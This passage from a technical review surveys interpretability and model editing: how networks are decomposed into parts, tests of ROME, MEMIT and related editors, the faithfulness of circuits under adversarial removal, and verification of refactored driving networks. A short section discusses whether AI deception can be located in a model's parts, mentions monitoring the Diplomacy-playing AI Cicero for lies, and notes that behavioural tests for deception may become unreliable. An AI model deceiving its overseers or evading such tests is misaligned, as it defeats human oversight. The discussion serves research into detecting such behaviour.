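|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| DBPedia, Wanda, single weights removed | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda, whole units removed | 38.0% | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia, mutual information, whole units removed | 34.9% | 0.87 | No |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |

Both image classifiers failed. Removing whole units made the components different but changed too many borderline answers. Removing single weights could preserve the answers only when the components were almost the same.

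One success and one failure on a single small language model are too little evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that language transformers are much easier to decompose than vision models. They note that the two text collections differ in too many ways to tell why decomposition worked on one and not the other.

Even the success is weaker evidence of modules than it looks. The largest overlap between components on DBPedia was 0.36. Two random halves of a network would overlap by about 0.33, because on average they share a quarter of its units and together cover three-quarters. With 14 components that each keep half the units, an average unit also belongs to seven of them. The original network may have been redundant enough to lose half its units without much harm. A stricter test would compare the learned components with random ones and check whether changing one component affects the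 others.

In another way, the definition is too strict. Suppose an image classifier had one clean module for detecting edges, which every class needed. A programmer would call that good design, but the definition would count the shared module as overlap between all the components. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of the vision models to information about each class being spread over many shared features, but shared modules like this one could produce the same result. Dividing a network by class can only reveal modules that correspond to classes, and most of what a general language model does isn't classification.

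### Whether complete reverse engineering is worth the effort

Segerie's practical objection applies even if a network does have clean parts. He compares the task to fixing a bug in a large program that the programmer barely understands. The programmer can patch the old code, or work out what the faulty module should do and write a new one. Segerie thinks rewriting is much easier. He thinks it would be easier still to have language models help write and refine readable programs that can do what the models do. He adds that a complete readable version of a leading model could be dangerous, because people could use it to speed up AI development.

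He also doubted that looking at parts would answer the most important safety questions. Deception, for example, might be so diffuse that no part of a model is deceptive by itself. He pointed to a method that monitored the behaviour of Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, to detect its lies. He also argued that the work done so far showed how much work complete understanding would take. The description of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names was already huge and still incomplete.

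Bushnaq agreed that interpretability was "basically of no practical use for anything" at the time, but thought this was normal for a new science. He blamed the long, incomplete descriptions on dividing networks into neurons and attention heads, which he considers the wrong units. On rewriting, he replied that nobody knew how to write GPT-3. People could already build databases in 2005, but they couldn't write a program that held a conversation, so the missing algorithms exist only in the weights. He also expects behavioural tests for deception to become unreliable as AI systems get smarter.

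The two partly address different goals. The editors described earlier can correct an outdated answer without a complete account of the network. Ruling out hidden behaviour requires something close to a complete account, because the behaviour could be in whatever the account leaves out. The best current decompositions fall well short of that, as VPD's results under adversarial testing show.

In 2023, Bushnaq didn't expect good interpretability to be especially difficult or to take especially long. Three years later, he and his colleagues decomposed a language model with only 67 million parameters, so Segerie's doubts about the effort required look justified so far. But Segerie's alternative hasn't been shown to take less effort, since nobody has yet written a readable program that matches GPT-3's command of language.

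## Do edits change what the model knows or only what it answers?

A network's weights can be edited in place even if it has no cleanly separated parts. The edit only has to produce the new answer and leave other answers unchanged, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do this for most facts on the standard tests. But the prompts for the new answer in those tests mostly use almost the same words as the edit. Someone who learns that the UK has a new prime minister can also mention it in conversation, deny that the previous one is still in office and work out who lives at 10 Downing Street. More recent studies test whether edited models can do such things, and how thousands of edits affect the models.

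### Tests that give the answer away

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether six editing methods could correct a model's wrong answers. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from three public collections and made each edit in a fresh copy of the model. After editing, Llama 2 chat (7 billion parameters) answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, averaged over the six methods, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

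Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct previous tokens instead of its own. Suppose the right answer has three tokens and the edited model gets only the first one wrong. In real use, that token would probably lead to a wrong answer. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces it with the right one, the model supplies the other two, and the edit scores 2/3. The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, so it misses any later errors. In Yang and colleagues' test, the model gets instructions along with the question and writes until it stops naturally. Another language model then judges the whole answer.

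To check that the new questions weren't just harder, they also ran both kinds of test on older datasets, using Llama 2 chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Average success fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the edits are tested.

Results differed widely between editors, which the averages don't show. GRACE and WISE, which store corrections outside the original weights, did worst, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then continued with something false. On QAEdit, GRACE scored below 2% on all three models. A corrected version of ROME still answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly, depending on the model. A form of fine-tuning scored 56% to 61%, so ROME's advantage over it was small for single edits.

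### Negated prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that editing methods rely on shortcuts. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Both look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, with no guarantee that the change is related to meaning.

They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, with each of nine editors. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should no longer complete with "English". The table shows how often Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion parameters) gave the new answer to ordinary and negated prompts.

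| Dataset | MEMIT, ordinary | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, ordinary | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The editors also failed when the edit was a negated statement. After MEMIT edits such as "is not English", the model still completed 81.5% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts with the word the edit had negated.

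The result is less surprising given that these editors insert the new value at the last token of the subject's name, here "Darrieux". A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its vectors at "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The inserted value pushes towards "English" in both cases, and later computation has to reverse the push when the sentence is negated.

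Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors fail on all four datasets, but the last row of the table doesn't support this. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama rarely gave the new answer after a negation, whichever editor they used. Some of the failures on the other datasets may come from the models rather than the edits. An unedited model might well complete "is not" with "French", and the main results don't include unedited models for comparison.

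In a second test, the model had to label a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but labelled only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. The correct label for an edited fact is always "true", so a model that labelled everything true would get a perfect score. After edits with another method, EMMET, the score on MQuAKE's statements was 74.1%, although the model gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the prompts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed what the model knows, though a low score is hard to explain if it did.

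### Whether the consequences follow

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested the consequences of edits with questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require a further step. Like Yang and colleagues, they let the model write freely and had another model judge the answers. They compared weight editors with SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt without changing the model.

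The table gives their zsRE results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Even the unedited model scores low on unrelated questions.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| ROME, sequence of edits | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
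| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| AlphaEdit, sequence of edits | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR, one new fact | 85.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| SCR, sequence of new facts | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit's edits had few consequences. But even SCR, which gives the model the new fact in plain words, got fewer than half of these questions right. Some of the questions must be hard for other reasons, so a score well below 100% doesn't by itself show that an edit was superficial. The gap between SCR's score and the editors' scores is better evidence.

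Ren and colleagues also read some of the edited models' reasoning. Even when an edit made the right next word likely, the model sometimes returned to the old fact as it reasoned, or supported the new one with an invented explanation. In these cases, at least, the edit changed the immediate answer without replacing the old knowledge.

### Does knowing where a fact is stored help?

ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name, restored part of the computation, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this prediction separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) knew. Many of these facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

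At each layer, the researchers compared two fractions:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true answer, and $q$ is the probability of the answer the edit inserts. If an edit raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.91, its rewrite score is $0.81/0.9 = 0.9$.

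The tracing effect and the rewrite score were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The researchers report similar results for other editors, models, datasets and measures of success.

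This is possible because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the weights the editor changed.

The result is weaker evidence of how good an edit can be, because there was little variation between layers for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Tracing also restored five neighbouring layers at once, so it located facts only roughly.

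Tracing did predict success on a different task, "fact forcing", in which the edit has to make the model give the correct answer even though the input contains the same noise as in tracing. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The experiments didn't test negated prompts or multi-step consequences, and editing the right location might matter more for those.

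### Why long sequences ruin a model

Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10%. General language ability also collapses in many editors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, explain this through the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

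$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Like a subcomponent in VPD, each piece reads from one direction, $v_i$, and writes to another, $u_i$. But here the reading directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the piece.

In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the components with the largest singular values, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values, recovered about 63% of the model's original performance on a set of language tasks. Random disturbances of a fixed size did the most harm when they affected the strongest reading directions. Zhang and colleagues also made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then, some of the strongest directions had turned nearly 90 degrees.

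The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. Performance started to fall around round 10, but the overall similarity between the old and new dominant parts of the matrix didn't drop sharply until after about round 15.

Their remedy, REVIVE, is a filter that works with existing editors. It finds the $k$ strongest pieces, enough to reach a chosen share of the sum of the singular values, and removes everything from an update that reads from or writes to their directions:

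$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k}\alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$$

For example, suppose $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and the chosen share is 90%. The first piece accounts for 10/11, or 91%, so the filter protects it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

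If an edit's key lay entirely along the first direction, the filter would remove the whole edit. In a large matrix, most keys have some component outside that direction, so part of the edit would remain.

On Llama 3, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, the filter raised MEMIT's success from 62.3% to 95.6%. Editors with the filter kept, on average, about 86% of the model's performance on the language tasks. Without it, performance on those tasks was near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

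REVIVE also greatly limits the growth of the weights. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm of the weight matrix from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE's filter, but only to 163 with it. The filter's benefit could therefore come from making updates smaller in general rather than from protecting particular directions. Testing a filter that removed equally large parts of each update in other directions would help separate the two explanations.

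Two other 2026 methods support the simpler explanation, since they also limit weight growth but don't single out dominant directions. One is the sequential rule from Liu, Liu and colleagues that exactly matches batch editing. When it was applied to MEMIT on Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), the size of the most affected layer grew only from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. The other, StableEdit from Ma and colleagues, rescales each edit using running averages and kept scores on general language tasks close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

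### Do the stable editors pass the same tests?

Reports of collapse and of stability differ partly because the same number of edits can involve very different numbers of weight updates. In the experiments with REVIVE, 10,000 edits took 100 updates, each containing 100 edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 separate updates. In that harder setting, they tested four older filters, but not REVIVE, on a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. The filters delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

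| Editor and model | Edits | Updates | Dataset | Success | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama 3 (8B) | 10,000 | 100 | CounterFact | 62.3% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, Llama 3 (8B) | 10,000 | 100 | CounterFact | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen 3 (8B) | 10,000 | 10,000 | CounterFact | 91.3% | 49.0% |
| StableEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 20,000 | 200 | zsRE | 90.6% | 88.4% |
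| StableEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 500,000 | 5,000 | WikiBigEdit | 72.4% | 66.9% |

The scores aren't directly comparable either. Liu, Liu and colleagues count the new answer as a success only if it is the model's most probable one. This is stricter than the usual CounterFact rule and probably explains some of the low paraphrase score. Their method scored 54.4% on paraphrases after only 1,000 edits, so most of the weakness was there long before any long-term damage. It also scored low on unrelated CounterFact prompts, with 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. They don't report the unedited model's score, which may be low too.

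These papers mostly show that a model can keep working after many edits. With the batch-equivalent rule, Qwen 3 scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 72.5% after 1,000. These scores don't measure whether the model has taken in the new facts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the newer, stricter evaluations, including the one by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

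StableEdit's results give a partial answer. After 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, success rose by about 40 percentage points to 78.9%, but the score on questions that require several steps of reasoning rose by only about seven, to 37.2%. The baseline for the reasoning score is a version edited without the rescaling, which scored 29.9%. Those edits had evidently done almost nothing, because the version's success, paraphrase and unrelated-question scores stayed within 0.03 points of the unedited model's.

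Another result suggests that some of the success of editing doesn't come from changing individual facts. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, Llama 3's score on supposedly unrelated questions rose from 0.3% before editing to 69.2% after 20,000 StableEdit edits. If the edits had left its other behaviour unchanged, the score would have stayed at 0.3%. The model most likely learned from the edits what form of answer the dataset expects. That may be useful, but it is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to changing selected facts.

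### An argument for limits in principle

Ren and colleagues argue that any local change to the weights is risky because of the shape of a model's activations. They collect activation vectors from $n$ inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which these vary, from the strongest to the weakest. Their argument depends on three assumptions:

- The activations vary far less along some directions than along others.
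- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect on the activations.
- The directions stay roughly the same over a short run of edits.

If the activations' singular value along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k$, their typical size there is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. An edit that shifts the activations by $c_k$ in that direction therefore causes a relative change of

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

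Suppose activations typically have size 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A shift of 0.1 is 0.1% of the typical size along the first direction but ten times the typical size along the second. If $T$ edits all add this same shift, the relative change is $T$ times as large. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions spread through later layers and eventually damage reasoning and unrelated knowledge.

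The formula follows directly from how they define relative change, so the argument depends on the assumptions and on whether relative change harms the model. Their measurements support the first assumption only in part. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was millions of times stronger than the weakest, but in most of the layers they list, the activations still effectively used over 75% of the available dimensions. The third assumption is least accurate for the weakest directions, which matter most to the argument, because they moved quickly under repeated edits. Ren and colleagues reply that this movement probably makes the damage worse. But it also means the simple calculation no longer describes what happens. Growth in proportion to $T$ is also a worst case, because edits that push in unrelated directions partly cancel.

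A large relative change may also be harmless if later layers make little use of the direction. Ren and colleagues tested the link by calculating rank correlations between the typical relative change and the edited model's scores. A value of −1 would mean that scores always fall as the change grows.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.77* | −0.20 |
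| Paraphrases | −0.86* | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated questions | −0.91* | −0.73* | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Consequences | −0.86* | −0.81* | −0.66 | 0.35 |

Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level. The theory fits ROME well and MEMIT on three of four scores, but WISE on only one and AlphaEdit on none. AlphaEdit's performance was fairly stable, so there may have been little decline to predict. The reported significance levels imply only nine measurements per editor. Both quantities can also change as edits accumulate, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

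REVIVE's results are hard to reconcile with the theory that relative change in weak directions is the main cause of collapse. Its filter forces edits into the weaker directions of the weight matrix, which probably overlap with those where activations vary least. If the theory were right, the filter should speed up collapse, but models lasted much longer with it. The conflict isn't exact, because REVIVE decomposes weights, while the analysis behind the theory decomposes activations.

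In Ren and colleagues' broader experiments, the damage to reasoning depended on the weight editor. After 100 edits, ROME had reduced accuracy on mathematical and other reasoning tasks almost to zero, but AlphaEdit left it close to the original level and sometimes slightly higher. The researchers didn't test REVIVE, StableEdit or the batch-equivalent rule. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and don't reject weight editing altogether.

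The practical case for retrieval is stronger than the theoretical case against editing. SCR, a retrieval system, beat every weight editor in the main comparison, and adding a fact to its store is quick. But it answers more slowly than an edited model, which runs as fast as before, because it has to search the store and process a longer prompt for every question.

### Which other beliefs should change?

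Even with a perfect editing method, we would need to know what to change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that researchers have treated editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. On this view, an edited model's answers should be logically consistent, but consistency alone rarely determines what those answers should be.

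Suppose a model has learned that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, that the fair took place in Seattle, and that the tower stands where the fair took place. An editor now inserts the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. At least one of the three earlier statements must then be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The fair may have been in Paris, the tower may have been built for something else, or someone may have moved it. Each choice has further consequences, for example for what visitors to Seattle saw in 1962.

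CounterFact makes this difficulty worse because its edits are false, so nobody can look up what else would be true. When a real fact changes, people can look up what else changed, but the edit doesn't include that information. For example, a model told who the new prime minister is can't infer from that whether the foreign secretary has changed too. A test of an edit's consequences is fair only if the answer follows from the edit and what the model already knows.

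*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists 12 open problems with the definition of the task, the benchmarks and the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit. One is that people want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that some claims used in earlier work, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too imprecise to be clearly true or false. The paper proposes testing editors more formally in a partly artificial setting. The designer of an artificial world can decide how its facts depend on one another, and so know which answers an edit should change.

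The assumption that models have beliefs is hard to check even for a single fact. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 gave the new answer to over 90% of CounterFact prompts, but usually labeled the same statement false when asked whether it was true. Neither response clearly shows what the model believes.

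## How can we tell that a rewritten network is still the same network?

An edit should change a network's answers, so one can test it by looking for the new answer. Refactoring is harder to check because it should change only the network's structure. At a minimum, the rewritten network's outputs should agree with the original's on tested inputs, which is called behavioural match. If the rewritten network is to be used to learn how the original works, it must also carry out the same computation, which is called mechanistic faithfulness.

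### Five standards

The table lists the main standards, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | A rewrite that does the task worse | Networks that make different mistakes |
| Equal outputs on test inputs | Different answers to the tested inputs | Differences on other inputs |
| Equal outputs with all unneeded parts removed at once | Leaving out a part whose removal changes the output | Parts that cancel each other out |
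| Equal outputs under the worst choice of removals | Cancelling parts | Bad combinations that the search doesn't find |
| Proof for all inputs | Any difference in outputs | A different computation with the same outputs |

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that two networks match. Two classifiers that are each right on 98% of images can still disagree on 4% of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All of them were right more than 96% of the time, but they used six different algorithms. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting.

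Comparing outputs one input at a time exposes different mistakes, but only on the inputs tested. Lee and colleagues therefore concentrated on borderline inputs, and Huang and colleagues required their programs to produce matching outputs on 90% of inputs up to three times as long as those in training.

A proof that two networks always give the same outputs doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. For example, a perfect sorting network and a perfect duplicate detector give the same answer for every list. So although a proof is the strongest evidence about outputs, the removal tests are better evidence about the computation. Some refactorings come with a proof. Serra and colleagues' algorithm removes a neuron only if it can prove that the outputs stay the same, and the translation of a transformer into D-RASP is exact if layer normalisation is linear.

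### Parts that cancel out

The worst-case standard exists because parts can cancel each other out, like the earlier pair, in which one part added 5 to a word's score and the other subtracted 5. Suppose a third part adds 3. Removing only one of the pair changes the total score from 3 to −2 or 8, but removing both leaves it at 3. Someone who tested the network by removing both together would wrongly conclude that the pair does nothing and that the +3 part is the whole circuit.

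Two standard scores for circuits make the same mistake. Arora and colleagues define them as follows, where $m(K)$ is the network's result when the parts in $K$ work normally and all others stay fixed at their average activation:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(K)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar K)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $K$ is the circuit, $\bar K$ is everything outside it, $M$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ means that no part works normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If fixing a part at its average reduces its contribution to zero, the +3 part alone has a faithfulness of $3/3 = 1$ and a completeness of $(5-5)/3 = 0$, so it counts as a perfect circuit.

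Some researchers would accept that conclusion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, but notes that removing several parts together may still leave it valid. The circuit with all three parts is locally minimal, but the smallest valid circuit contains only the +3 part. On this view the cancelling pair is unnecessary, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues count both of its parts as important.

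A circuit meant only to reproduce the output can leave the pair out, but one meant to predict what happens when someone edits the +5 part has to include it. The pair could also be a single mechanism made of two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that requiring rank-one subcomponents to be removable separately is stricter than requiring this of whole mechanisms, but they don't know whether the stricter requirement causes serious problems in practice.

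### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues compared lenient and strict removal in a 67-million-parameter language model they had decomposed with VPD. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this probability high. The search ended with six subcomponents when the set only had to produce the right word with everything outside it removed, and with 150 when it also had to withstand random and adversarial removals.

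| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with six kept | With 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most harmful combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give a convincing account of the prediction. Four of them register "princess" as female and carry this information to the next word through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The complete model does rely on the "female" path, since removing the path's last subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his".

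But the six subcomponents leave out most of the computation. The full model also contains paths that favour other words, and the six can't suppress those. When all the other subcomponents are off, there is nothing to suppress, so "her" becomes more likely than in the original model. The adversary can make the prediction fail by turning some of the competing paths back on. Random removal doesn't expose the problem, because the probability of "her" rises further, to 0.969.

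The set of 150 is much more robust, but the fall from 0.586 to 0.443 shows that it is still incomplete. Results for "The prince lost" were similar. The strict search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the set for the princess, and adversarial removal lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383.

In the researchers' other example, the model has to close a bracket. After `< u , v`, it predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. When they removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at `v` from the complete model, the probability fell to 0.015, but it stayed at about 1 when they removed the same subcomponents from the pruned version with everything outside it off. Adversarial removal correctly gave a low probability, 0.021.

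### What this means for other circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method of finding circuits by masking parts without an adversary, including much of the published work. Their leniently pruned circuits often did better at the task than the model, with accuracy close to 100%. That should be a warning sign, since an accurate copy would also reproduce the model's uncertainty. If removing everything gives "her" a probability near zero, the six subcomponents have a faithfulness of $0.895/0.586$, or about 1.5, when it should be 1.

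Their direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so the claim about other methods is an extrapolation. Drori's results support that claim, because pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task that the model had probably never learned.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness, which occurs when two different circuits each preserve nearly all of a model's performance on a task. In the strong form, the circuits share few connections. Passing the usual test then can't show that a circuit is *the* circuit for the task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The worse circuit sometimes got the better faithfulness score, even though the method had already found a better circuit.

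The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed part. Gao and colleagues freeze nodes at their average values, but they acknowledge that this can put the model into states that never occur in normal use, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may need. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this shouldn't matter. Gao and colleagues' circuits didn't do well under this method. They argue that using averages doesn't reduce faithfulness much, but they would like future methods to pass the full causal scrubbing test.

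### When the worst case is too strict

An adversary can also reject a good description. A network in superposition may have many idle circuits whose small errors normally cancel, and an adversary can keep only the errors that add up. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of the kind of failure the test is meant to detect. Suppose someone removes the subcomponents that a model needs only for biology. The model should behave as before on every other subject. The removal is very unlikely to leave only errors that add up on some unrelated text, and if it did, only that text would be affected. But if the decomposition had a systematic flaw, the same edit could harm the model's performance on many unrelated texts.

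For this reason, they normally evaluate with an adversary that must choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts. The princess test covers only one prediction in one prompt, so the adversary may have exploited harmless noise, and part of the fall from 0.586 to 0.443 may not matter. This is less of a concern for the bracket example, because the researchers removed a fixed group of subcomponents from the complete model without using an adversary.

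Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals that people are likely to make, which implies that a decomposition could be good enough for one purpose and not for another. We can tell from 0.443 that the set of 150 is better than the set of six, but without a pass mark we can't tell whether the larger set is good enough.

### How much error replacement models leave

Replacement models built from transcoders often fail the simpler test of matching the original's outputs, which differ noticeably from theirs. Paulo and Belrose found that putting a transcoder in a single layer of Pythia 160M set the model back to the level of a version trained on a quarter of the data. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained in the usual way left more error than VPD at the same sparsity, but VPD's error isn't negligible. With only the needed subcomponents on, the typical probability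 of the right next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%.

A large error shows that a replacement has missed something, but a replacement with a small error may still work differently from the original. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have made the version with only the needed subcomponents almost perfect by training for that result directly, but this wouldn't have meant that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. An error figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the method was trained to minimize that same error.

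### A proof about a different network

Some engineers accept a rewritten network whose outputs differ from the original's because they want to prove something about the new network. Verification programs can prove that a network's output stays within safe limits for a whole range of inputs. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) deals with networks that steer cars and drones and were too complex for these programs.

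The method first changes the architecture by dropping layers, reducing the number of neurons in a layer, or removing the shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block. It then trains the new network by distillation, adjusting it until its outputs are close to the original's on the same images. The new network doesn't reuse any of the original's weights, and nothing guarantees that the two are equivalent.

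One of the original networks, DAVE-2, has 82,669 neurons and computes a steering angle from a camera image. Shriver and colleagues wrote ten safety properties, each requiring the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when every pixel value in a particular photograph changes by at most 2. The images have 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, so with whole-number pixel values, a single property can cover up to $5^{30{,}000}$ images, which is too many to test one by one.

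The table compares the original with two refactored versions. The error is the mean squared difference from the original's steering angle.

| Network | Neurons | Error | Properties proved | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 | Over 5 hours on average |
| Two layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 | Just under 3 hours |
| Nearly all layers dropped | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 | Seconds |

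If the angles are in radians, these errors correspond to typical differences of about 3 and 14 degrees. The least accurate copy was also the easiest to verify. A network that gave almost the same angle for every image would drive badly, but it would still satisfy many such properties, at least on fairly straight roads.

A proof about the new network $N'$ applies to the original $N$ only if one also knows how far apart the two can be. For any image $x$ with correct angle $y$,

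$$|N(x)-y| \;\le\; |N(x)-N'(x)| + |N'(x)-y|$$

Suppose the proof shows that the new network's output is within 8 degrees of the correct angle on every image that the property covers. If the two networks never differed by more than 2 degrees on those images, the original would be within 10 degrees. But distillation only makes the difference small on average over sampled images. It doesn't limit how large the difference can be on the worst image, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the original.

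A counterexample is easier to transfer. If the verifier finds an image on which the new network steers wrongly, anyone can run that image through the original to see whether it makes the same mistake. Even this becomes difficult if the refactoring changes the input. To verify a drone network within a day, Shriver and colleagues had to shrink its images from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, so many full-size images correspond to each small one.

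None of this is a problem if the new network replaces the old one, as Shriver and colleagues intend, because the proof then covers the network that controls the car. It would be a problem if someone kept using DAVE-2 and treated the proof as evidence about it.

### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

Distillation also leaves open whether the new network uses the original's algorithm. Sun and Toneva developed a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this test, they generate variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should not change the algorithm.

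In each round, they check whether each network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The distance depends on how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If $s$ is the number of times the variant was at least as close over $n$ rounds, with two comparisons per round, their score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

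If the networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time. Then $s$ is about $n$, and the score is close to 1. If the variant is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. For example, if the variant is closer in 180 of 200 comparisons, the score is $1 - |1.8 - 1| = 0.2$.

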